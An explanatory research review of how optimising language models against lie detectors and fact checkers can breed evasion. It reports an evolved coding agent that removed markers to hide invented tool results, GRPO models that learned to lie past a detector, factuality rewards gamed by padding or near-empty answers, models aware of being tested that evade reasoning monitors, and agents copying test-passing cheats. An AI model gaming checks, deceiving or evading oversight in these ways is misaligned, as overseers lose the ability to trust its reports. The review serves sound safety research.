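A search for a truth checker's errors could fail in an equivalent way if the second evaluator wrongly labeled a true answer false. The archive would then record an evasion, even though the checker was right to pass the answer. A developer can reduce this risk by making specific changes to accurate texts, as Zheng and colleagues did when they shuffled the events in summaries. People can also inspect the results, because an archive with ten topics and ten ways of misleading has only 100 entries, however many answers the search has tested.

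An empty cell is harder to interpret, because the checker may be sound there or the search may have been too short. Testing 100,000 answers one at a time would take about 139 days with the original fact-checking program that Chen and colleagues used, and less than six days with their faster version.

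## What happened when models were selected by lie detectors and fact checkers?

The evasive liars and vague models described so far were hypothetical, but in one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an evolutionary algorithm did select against false statements. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit software, including their own code. The algorithm starts with a single agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each iteration, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring, and the parent proposes and makes a change to itself. The altered copy joins the archive if it can still edit code. The language model's weights stay the same, and only the program around it evolves.

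### Breeding agents that don't invent results

The language model in this run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes invented tool results when its input became very long. For example, instead of running a program's tests, it wrote a test command and a report that every test had passed. To catch this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to its record of each real tool call. If the markers also appeared in text the model had written itself, the model was imitating a tool call.

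Each agent worked on three programming tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for having no invented results in its logs. Only an agent with no invented results could earn up to one more point, for using tools in every call to the language model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

The run lasted 150 iterations and produced two promising agents. One scored 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved their records of tool calls, which made invented results easier to spot, and had then tried various remedies, such as deleting a claimed result from the output if no tool had run. The other scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the original agent, but it had not solved the problem. Despite an instruction to leave the markers alone, it had stopped writing them, so the scoring program could not find the invented results.

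A developer who kept only the top-scoring agent would have discarded the better one. The archive kept both, but a person had to read the code to tell which was better.

The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents while the agents edited themselves. Exploits were more frequent when the scoring code was visible, although Zhang and colleagues give no counts. Hiding the scoring code could not prevent this exploit, because the markers were in the agent's own code, where any descendant could remove them.

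### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave tested a checker that the model could not edit. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. They counted an answer as deceptive only if it contradicted the background facts, which left little room for dispute about what was true.

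The experiment imitates a company with two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a pleasing lie if they don't notice it's a lie, while expensive experts recognise lies and prefer the truth. The company can afford expert labels for only a few examples, so it uses those to train a lie detector and sends the experts only the answers the detector flags.

Cundy and Gleave trained their detector on 5% of the examples and simulated the labellers for the rest. If a truthful answer has reward R₁ and a deceptive one has reward R₂, the simulated labellers pick the truthful answer with probability e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). Cundy and Gleave set the rewards at 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie, so the labellers choose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time and a detected lie over the truth about 12% of the time.

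They then trained Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters on these choices in two ways. DPO, the off-policy method, trained the model directly on the fixed pairs of answers. For GRPO, the on-policy method, they also trained a reward model to predict the labellers' choices, then used it to score the language model's own answers. The detector affected only the labels. It always read the original model's activations, so a trained model could evade it only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations.

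GPT-4o judged how often the trained models lied. Three of the resulting models show the pattern:

| Training method | Detector's true positive rate | Share of answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of deceptive answers jumped to more than 85% once the detector's true positive rate fell below about 75%, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of the lies. With DPO, the share of lies rose gradually as the detector got worse, but stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

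The 57% detector is the most revealing case because the average lie earned less than the truth, 0.29 against 1 by the formula 2 − 3t. Labellers would have preferred the truth in about 62% of pairs. The GRPO model still lied almost all the time, because it learned to tell lies that the detector missed. The evasive liars in the worked example with three kinds of model took over for the same reason.

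GRPO and DPO learned from the same labels, so Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO tries several answers to each question and learns which ones the reward model scores highly. DPO trains on one pair of answers per question, and it seems to have learned little more than how often labellers prefer lies. With a detector that catches 82% of lies, labellers would prefer the lie in about 23% of pairs, and the DPO model lied 15% of the time.

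### What kept the models honest

When the detector was mediocre, with a true positive rate of about 70%, the strength of the KL penalty (β) had a large effect on the GRPO model. Around 90% of the model's answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and this share fell towards zero as β increased. For DPO, changing β made no significant difference.

With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, GRPO produced mostly honest models and the penalty mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to the data containing too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn to prefer them. If they are right, the models were honest partly because the reward model had not learned which lies the detector missed. This is supported by another of their experiments, in which GRPO generally produced more lies at the same detection rate when given a more powerful reward model, trained on the true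 rewards. Improving the reward model without improving the detector could therefore make the trained model less honest.

Almost all of the evasive answers scored below the alarm threshold used in training, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping some additional monitoring out of training so that developers can check whether a model has adapted to the detector.

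The experiment used one dataset, fairly small models that Meta had already trained to be honest, and simulated labellers that followed a fixed rule. Every comparison paired a truth with a lie, and the detector's training examples closely resembled the ones it later judged. The 75% threshold comes from this setup, and Cundy and Gleave expect the exact value to vary with the dataset.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

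A follow-up from the same organisation, FAR.AI, tested whether the approach would fail with more capable models. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the on-policy experiment on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model ended about equally far from its reference model.

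With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The team counted undetected lies using one fixed threshold for all models rather than the one used in training, so these figures are better for comparing models than for estimating how many lies would go undetected in practice. The downward trend was reliable only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, and the largest model had few runs.

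Model size had two opposing effects on lying. With weaker detectors, larger reward models learned the labellers' preference for undetected lies more accurately, which pushed the language models towards lying. But larger language models lied less before reinforcement learning began, and the KL penalty kept them near that starting point. In 12 of 14 groups of experiments, Hollinsworth and colleagues could not tell which effect was stronger. The improvement with size therefore depends on starting with a reference model that is already fairly honest.

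Detectors did worse when their training data differed from the answers they judged. One trained on answers from other sources flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers when set to a high detection rate. A detector trained on MASK, the honesty benchmark from Ren and colleagues, kept undetected lies nearly as rare as one trained on the right dataset. But at a true positive rate of 90%, it flagged more than 30% of the Qwen models' truthful answers.

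Such false alarms did not appear to encourage evasion in the team's tests, although one would expect them to because they lower the reward for telling the truth. The team used a cheaper version of the method, which has no expert review and gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, even if it is true. With good detectors, it did about as well as the original, leaving roughly 10% to 20% undetected lies. It did no worse with the MASK detector, whose false alarm rate reached about 50% for one model. These experiments measured deception, not whether the answers were otherwise useful.

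Both studies kept the detector out of the reward. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that models trained with a detector in the reward have learned to evade it, unless the KL penalty was strong enough or the detector's penalty had a suitable weight. Penalising a model for reasoning that reveals misconduct can also teach it to hide the misconduct.

### Rewarding supported claims

Fact-checking programs create a different problem because they count claims. Precision is the share of claims that evidence supports, so an answer with a single safe claim can have perfect precision. Chen and colleagues found that a model could learn to give much shorter answers when they rewarded only precision.

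Also rewarding the number of correct claims encourages models to pad their answers. In an early experiment, a model that was asked who Leon Wildes was answered that he was an immigration attorney, added that few details about his work were available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and almost entirely true, but it contained very little about Wildes.

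Their solution was a reward with three terms. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports F of them, the reward is:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. J is 1 if a model judge picks the answer over the original model's, and 0 if not. λ and μ are weights. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that the 1 in the denominator, which prevents division by zero, also weakens the incentive to be brief. A single correct claim scores only 1/2, while an answer with seven correct claims out of ten scores 7/11, or 0.64. Under plain precision, the single claim would score 100% and the longer answer 70%.

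Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several combinations of the terms. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
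| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail gave the highest precision but the worst win rate, because the model padded its answers with true but general statements. Adding the judge to the precision reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. Chen and colleagues chose this version, which gave the reward for detail a weight of zero, as their main model.

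DPO on the preference pairs reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. Off-policy training was the safer choice with a lie detector, but it did worse than GRPO here. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the answers in each pair were matched for length but not for relevance.

It is harder to say how much truer the answers became, because VeriScore both supplied the reward and measured the result, though the two versions used different underlying models. Answers that VeriScore wrongly passes would raise both the reward and the measured score. The researchers did not have people check the answers because they considered that too expensive.

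### Measuring what an answer leaves out

Precision doesn't measure omissions, so several later methods reward coverage more directly. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a checklist for each question from facts the model already knew. They sampled eight answers from the original model, split them into claims and kept the important claims that Wikipedia supported. During training, they rewarded the model for covering the checklist and for not contradicting it. A small separate model also estimated whether each claim was true.

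They tested these rewards separately and in combination with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On a benchmark of questions based on Wikipedia, rewarding only the estimated truth of the claims raised precision from 43.5% to 72.4% but cut coverage from 66.1% to 36.9%. Rewarding only the checklist gave 67.8% coverage and 42.4% precision. Their preferred combination improved both measures, to 68.1% coverage and 55.2% precision, but raised precision much less than rewarding truth alone.

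The same tests show why a judge's preference is a poor measure of truth. On another benchmark, a judge preferred the checklist-only model to the original in 95% of comparisons, although the checklist-only model's precision was slightly lower (67.2% versus 68.5%). The model rewarded only for truthful claims had a precision of 79.3% but won 36.8% of its comparisons.

Other teams have run into this problem with rewards for accuracy and with rewards for completeness. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) starts with a reward for claims that the evidence supports and adds a list of what a good answer to each question should contain. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) starts with such lists, which models had learned to exploit, and adds a requirement that every part of an answer be necessary and correct. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), models rewarded for staying faithful to source documents exploited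 the reward by copying them, and common defences only moved the exploit elsewhere.

### Independent tests of factuality rewards

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five published methods for making models more factual, including Chen and colleagues', but could not fully reproduce any of them. They also trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each method and compared the results on four benchmarks, where no method substantially improved on the original model.

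The reproduction is weak evidence about Chen and colleagues' method because the team used only a tenth of the published training steps and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9% in the reproduction, compared with a rise from 25.9% to 47.1% in the original study. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with a VeriScore reward as a baseline for their own method. They measured a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims. With the baseline, this score rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but fell slightly for two Qwen models, from 60.6 to 59.9 and from 65.6 to 65.2. The benefit may therefore depend on the starting model.

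One of the five reproduced methods, FAITH, also produced a real case of the minimal answer. It trains a model on questions with short answers and rewards a response if it appears within the correct answer. When Amatya and colleagues asked the resulting model for biographies, it made 0.6 claims on average, compared with 27.6 for the original model. Its precision was 37.4%, the highest of all the models, while the original model's was 35.1%.

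Another method, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p earns 3p − 1 on average by answering, so declining earns more whenever p is below two-thirds. The released KnowRL model declined most of the questions in SimpleQA, a benchmark of short, difficult factual questions. Declining may have been honest, but the published measure ignores declined questions, so the model's score rose partly because it answered fewer questions. In some of the team's own runs, the model went further and collapsed into refusing.

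Chen and colleagues' method had the opposite effect on SimpleQA. Before training, the model declined 81% of the questions and answered about 15% wrongly. Afterward, it declined 41% and answered about 53% wrongly. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA also fell, from 41.6% to 23.1%. A developer who tested only long answers would have missed these changes. Reinforcement learning itself hardly changed accuracy on either benchmark, so the earlier stage, in which the model imitated selected answers in a new format, probably caused most of the harm.

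Amatya and colleagues also report that the reward in Chen and colleagues' method rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims, and that 36% of the trained model's biographies contained some. They call this reward hacking. But the share ranged from 36% to 46% among the models that gave long answers, so their short training run does not show that the reward made such claims more common.

The researchers' test of VeriScore may be their most useful result for judging this line of research. Two of them labelled 300 claims by hand. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so training against it would penalise many claims that the evidence supports. Checking biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web searches lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the methods' ranking. This effect was larger than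 that of any training method.

### Training on human approval

Before these experiments, the best-known evidence that models learn to get past a judge involved human judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to earn human approval, then asked 45 people to judge the models' work. The evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

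In three experiments by Wen and colleagues, training with human feedback raised evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were barely more correct. In one of the question-answering experiments, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after it. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 points. The researchers concluded that human feedback can make models more convincing without making them more correct.

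They also tested a detector that had been almost perfect at recognising when another model was writing deliberately flawed programs. The detector did no better than chance on the newly trained models. One possible reason is that these models were mistaken rather than lying.

The evidence for the main finding now looks much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They corrected and reran only one of the experiments, and found no support for the original claims. In their ICLR article, they say they do not question the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

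## Does selecting among many models differ from training one?

GRPO and DPO, the methods behind most of these results, change a single model by following gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the training objective. Evolution strategies, an older family of methods, needs no gradients. It makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores them, and moves the model towards the better ones. Researchers long assumed this could not work for large language models, because random changes to billions of weights seemed unlikely to include useful ones. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that it does work, and reported that it was less prone than GRPO to exploiting the score.

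### How evolution strategies train a language model

Qiu and colleagues used a population of 30. Each round goes like this:

1. The program draws 30 sets of random noise. Each set contains one normally distributed number for every weight in the model.
2. It multiplies each set by a small constant, σ, and adds it to the weights, which gives 30 variants of the model.
3. Each variant answers the training questions, always choosing the most likely next word or word fragment, and receives a reward.
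4. The program subtracts the average reward from each variant's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, Z, is positive for variants that did better than average.
5. It moves the original weights towards the noise that did well and away from the noise that did badly, then discards the variants.

If θ stands for the weights, ε₁ to ε_N for the sets of noise and α for the learning rate, the update is:

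θ_new = θ + α(Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N)/N

For example, a single weight might have three variants, with noise of 1.2, −0.5 and −0.7 and rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The Z values are 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, so dividing the sum in brackets by 3 gives about 0.85. With a learning rate of 0.0005, the weight rises by about 0.0004. No variant survives, unlike the robot controllers that leave copies of themselves.

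The method can be a strong optimiser. On Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, it beat GRPO on all seven models the team tested. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, went from 0.1% accuracy to 14.4%, while GRPO got it to 0.5% at best. The team tuned GRPO's settings separately for each model but used the same settings for every run of evolution strategies.

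### A reward for short answers

To compare how the two methods handle a flawed score, Qiu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to be concise. Each question came with the shortest correct answer, and the reward was the negative of the difference in length between that answer and the model's. For "Name one primary color", the shortest answer was "Red". The reward ignored content, so "Dog" would have earned the maximum reward too.

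The table gives averages over four runs. The rewards are evidently rescaled, since the formula cannot give a positive number.

| Method | KL penalty (β) | Reward | KL divergence from original model | Exploit seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.001 | none | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
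| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.0015 | none | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

With little or no KL penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols instead of words. Evolution strategies never did, although it had no penalty and earned similar rewards. Its rewards also varied less, with a standard deviation of at most 0.008, compared with at least 0.038 for GRPO. The averages leave out the runs that exploited the reward, so the first two rows make GRPO look better than it was.

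This evidence comes from one task, one model and a few runs. The team also defined an exploit so narrowly that a wrong but sensible word would not have counted, and they used a low KL divergence as a sign that the model still answered well. For a truth checker, the failure that matters is a fluent but false answer, which is harder to notice than nonsense symbols.

### Would evasion be too fragile to pay?

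Qiu and colleagues' main explanation is that each update in evolution strategies improves the average score of all the variants that noise might produce around the current weights. A solution that stops working after a slight change gets a poor average, and they argue that an exploit is usually fragile in this way. They also say that direct evidence is still missing for their broader account, in which noise in the weights smooths out a jagged reward landscape.

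The rewards from Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiment can show what the argument would imply for evasion. The reward was 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. Suppose a model has learned to evade the detector, and a share q of its noisy variants still evade it. If the other variants tell lies that the detector catches, the average reward is 2q − (1 − q), or 3q − 1. A truthful model whose variants are all truthful averages 1, so evasion scores higher only if more than two-thirds of the variants still evade the detector. But if the other variants tell the truth, the average is 1 + q, and evasion scores higher even if very few variants still evade the detector. Averaging over a neighbourhood therefore protects against an exploit only if failed versions of it score worse than the truth.

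Nonsense symbols may well meet that condition, since a slightly altered model could produce a long string of them and lose most of its reward. A broad habit, such as leaving out awkward facts or denying that anything unusual has happened, probably would not be fragile. The noise has to be small enough that the variants remain fluent and keep most of what the model knows, so a general manner of answering should survive it just as well. The near-constant lying of Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models looks more like a habit than a string of words that happened to earn a high reward.

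Someone could check this with little compute by adding noise of the same size to the weights of those evasive models and counting how many copies still get past the detector. A more compute-intensive experiment would be to run evolution strategies against the detector from the start.

Qiu and colleagues expect models trained this way to withstand later changes to their weights, including further fine-tuning. This robustness is useful when the behaviour is good, but if the models learned to be evasive, it would make the evasion harder to train away.

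Their second explanation is that evolution strategies avoided the exploit because it did not find it. GRPO samples its answers at random, so it occasionally produces a symbol that happens to score well. If a model gives such an answer once in 10,000 attempts, 30,000 samples have a 95% chance of including it at least once, and GRPO can then reinforce it. Evolution strategies uses each variant's most likely answer, so it produces the symbol only if the noise makes it the top choice. Using only the most likely answers would give little protection against a vague or flattering reply, which may already be a model's most likely answer to a hard question.

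### Follow-up work in 2026

Later studies complicate the general case for evolution strategies, though they are less directly relevant to exploits. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports that the method matches GRPO's accuracy but changes the weights differently. Matching GRPO is a more modest result than the large advantage on Countdown. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports broader coverage of reasoning problems than GRPO. Coverage usually means the share of problems a model solves in at least one of many attempts.

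The sharpest challenge comes from *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), which tested the method on several datasets and tracked the model's other abilities as training continued. In catastrophic forgetting, a model loses earlier abilities while it learns a new task. The paper criticises Qiu and colleagues for not analysing this thoroughly. A model that forgets facts becomes less truthful without exploiting the checker, and a checker that covers only the training task would not detect the loss.

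Changes in the direction of weight updates may also explain why some runs exploit a reward. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the main directions of the updates changed much more in runs that exploited the reward than in clean ones. When they restricted the updates to directions taken from clean training, the exploits appeared later. They used ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so at least some of the protection does not require a population.

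An advantage of scoring whole models is that the score can depend on how several answers relate to each other. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used evolution strategies to train a model's answers to agree with its separate statements about whether it knew them. Standard gradient training handles this awkwardly because it usually learns from one example at a time. A developer could score honesty in the same way, by comparing a model's neutral answers with the ones it gives under pressure, though a model that told the same lie in both cases would still pass.

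### Populations of training runs

Population-based training combines gradients with selection. Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in 2017, mainly to find good training settings without repeating the whole training process many times. A few dozen models train side by side, each with its own learning rate and other settings, and the program scores them all from time to time. In one version, the program replaces the weights and settings of a model in the bottom fifth with those of one in the top fifth, multiplies each setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and continues training.

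Gradients do most of the learning here, but selection acts on the settings, which could include the KL penalty. With a mediocre detector, Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models mostly lied when the penalty's coefficient, β, was below 0.05. A population that started at 0.1 could fall below that after multiplying β by 0.8 four times. Undetected lies receive more reward than the truth, so a program that chose survivors by the same reward would favour models with a weaker penalty, and could remove the safeguard even though no gradient pushed β down.

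A developer can avoid this by fixing the penalty in advance or by choosing survivors with a different measure from the one used in training. Jaderberg and colleagues did the latter with machine translation. They trained the models on example translations with gradients as usual, but selected among them using BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones.

Choosing among finished checkpoints is a much weaker form of selection than training. Picking one of 20 conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information from the checker to the final model. It can keep a way of evading the checker that training has already produced, but it cannot build one up step by step, as a thousand rounds of training can.

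The main danger in selecting from a small set of checkpoints is picking one that scored well by luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70% and a developer tests each on 500 questions. The standard error is about 2 points, so if the scores varied independently, the best score would be nearly 74% on average. The real inflation is smaller because checkpoints from one run tend to miss the same questions. Retesting the best checkpoint on new questions would reveal the inflation.

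Selecting among models with a truth checker would not help if training had already used the same checker. In the worked example with three kinds of model, a developer who chose by score would take the last generation, which was also the least truthful.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares exploits that arise from changing weights, selecting among outputs and revising prompts. Wahi shows that how far each method moves from the original model is not enough to rank the methods by vulnerability. In a small example with a fixed list of possible outputs, changing where the scoring error occurred changed which behaviour each method favoured.

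### Is evolution a good guide to gradient training?

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) is a well-known argument against the comparison. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI system's abilities improve suddenly and its good behaviour fails to keep up. People who expect one often point to humans, whom natural selection shaped to leave descendants but who now use contraception.

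Pope replies that natural selection shaped human behaviour only indirectly. It adjusted genomes, which set up a brain and some basic drives, and each person then learned from experience. Most of that learning disappeared at death until culture began to pass it on. Gradient training adjusts the learned behaviour directly and keeps the result. The gap between what natural selection favoured and what people want is therefore weak evidence of what a trained model will want.

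Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse: An opinionated review* (2025), thinks the comparison is stronger for future systems that keep learning on their own, as people have kept inventing things without needing further genetic changes. This part of the dispute, about the goals and abilities of advanced AI, remains open.

The lessons about exploited scores depend much less on this difference. Karl Sims's genomes specified his creatures' bodies and controllers directly, without any learning during their lifetimes, and the creatures still fell over instead of walking. An exploit needs only a score that differs from the real goal, some variation in behaviour, and a process that makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Gradient training can provide all three. The lie-detector experiments also suggest that using gradients doesn't by itself determine whether a model exploits its score. GRPO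 and DPO both use gradients, but only the models trained with GRPO, which explores, jumped to almost constant lying.

Two differences limit how far the older cases apply. The first is that a pretrained language model already gives many true answers, which selection can reward from the first round, but it has also learned excuses, hedges and flattery from human writing. Its exploits are therefore likely to read as ordinary prose, which makes them much harder to notice than a tower toppling over.

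The other difference is precision. A variant in evolution strategies gets a single reward for everything it does, while gradient training can raise or lower the probability of particular words in a particular answer. This precision helps gradient training correct a specific mistake when the checker is right, but it also helps the model learn exactly which wording passes when the checker is wrong.

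### Models that recognise a test

Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to respond to the fixed inputs of their test, though they had no concept of a test. A language model is trained on text about evaluations, so it may infer from the way a question is written that it is being evaluated.

Recent models do this often. The news site Forkast reported that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that the model mentioned being evaluated much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns readers to take this into account, since a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

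OpenAI's system card for the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that, in some tests, the new model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that the earlier model was often aware of a test without mentioning it. If so, counts of evaluation awareness based on what models write are too low. The finding about monitors matters for truth checkers because, in Cooney and colleagues' comparison, the detector that read a model's reasoning was the only one that did well on models trained to lie.

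None of this shows that the models lie whenever they think nobody is checking, but selection would have trouble removing one that did. Suppose a model tells the truth whenever it recognises a test, which happens with probability r, and otherwise lies. With a detector that catches 70% of lies and the rewards used above, the model earns 1.1(1 − r) less on average than a truthful one. At r = 0.5 the gap is 0.55, and selection would quickly eliminate the liar. At r = 0.99 the gap is 0.011, small enough to be hard to distinguish from random differences between models. The argument applies equally to evolution strategies, GRPO and the choice of a checkpoint, because all three use only the model's behaviour during scoring.

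### Cheating that spreads by imitation

In all these methods, a successful behaviour spreads through weights or settings. When agents can read one another's work, it can also spread through that work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which language models solved programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing special code to pass that test and allowed an agent to stop and explain the problem instead.

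When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' programs, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents whose record contained a cheat that the check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In later experiments, Vaid planted the records and changed one feature at a time, which makes it much clearer that seeing the cheat caused the difference.

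Part of the effect came from the label. Vaid told 68 lone agents that programs count as accepted if they pass the visible tests, and 30 of them cheated. Of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not get this message, 4 cheated. But rejected cheats also showed other agents how to cheat. When an AI reviewer screened the programs, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

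Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest programs of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated. In the first round after it was planted, 11% of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds.

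The cheating did not always persist. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Behavior also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

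The faulty programming test resembles a truth checker that rejects a true answer, although cheating on a test is not the same as lying. If one agent's cheat is accepted, another agent could learn it in one step by reading it, without any change to its weights. Something similar happened among theorem-proving agents at Google DeepMind, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent found that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the false ones.

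We don't know how strongly cheating spreads outside such experiments. OpenAI agents that broke out of a cybersecurity test in 2026 exchanged exploits on a message board, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Some of the apparent spread may therefore reflect which agents found the board rather than the influence of what they read there.

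Vaid recommends labelling a program as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For factual answers, a developer could add each one to the shared record only after it also passes a second checker that the agents never see.

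## What happens when the checker or the audience evolves too?

In most of the experiments described so far, the checker stayed the same while the models changed. A developer could instead retrain the checker after each round to catch the latest evasions. Researchers in evolutionary computation call this coevolution, because each candidate's score depends on other candidates that are evolving too. Coevolution has found better solutions than evolution against a fixed set of tests, but it has also produced long runs where both sides kept adapting and neither improved.

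### Tests that evolve

In *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Researchers had spent years looking for the shortest list that sorts any 16 numbers. The best network in 1962 had 65 steps, and its discoverers conjectured that nobody could do better, but by 1969 the record was 60.

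Hillis scored each network by the share of sample inputs that it sorted correctly. He ran populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations, starting them with the 32 opening steps that most of the best known networks share. The best network had 65 steps. Populations tended to settle on a few imperfect designs after a few hundred generations, and by then most of the tests were too easy to show which networks were better.

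He then evolved the tests as well. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 inputs, and it scored a point for every input that its opposing network failed to sort. When a flawed design became common, inputs that exposed the flaw left more offspring, and the design lost its advantage. These runs did not tend to get stuck, even after tens of thousands of generations. The best network had 61 steps. Each generation also took less computing time, because a few hard inputs were enough to test a network.

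The parasites determined which inputs a network was tested on, but not what counted as sorted, so they could score only by finding real flaws. The closest equivalent for truthfulness is a program that searches for hard questions with known answers. Retraining the checker itself is riskier because its verdict on an answer can then change between rounds even though the facts stay the same.

### How coevolution fails

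Suppose a model can mislead people by leaving out a fact or by denying it. After each round, the developer retrains the checker on the model's latest lies. The new checker catches 90% of that kind of lie and 20% of the other kind, so the model switches to the other kind. After three rounds, testing every checker on every model's lies would give these detection rates:

| Checker | Model 1 (omits facts) | Model 2 (denies facts) | Model 3 (omits facts) |
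|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on model 1's lies | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Trained on model 2's lies | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Trained on model 3's lies | 90% | 20% | 90% |

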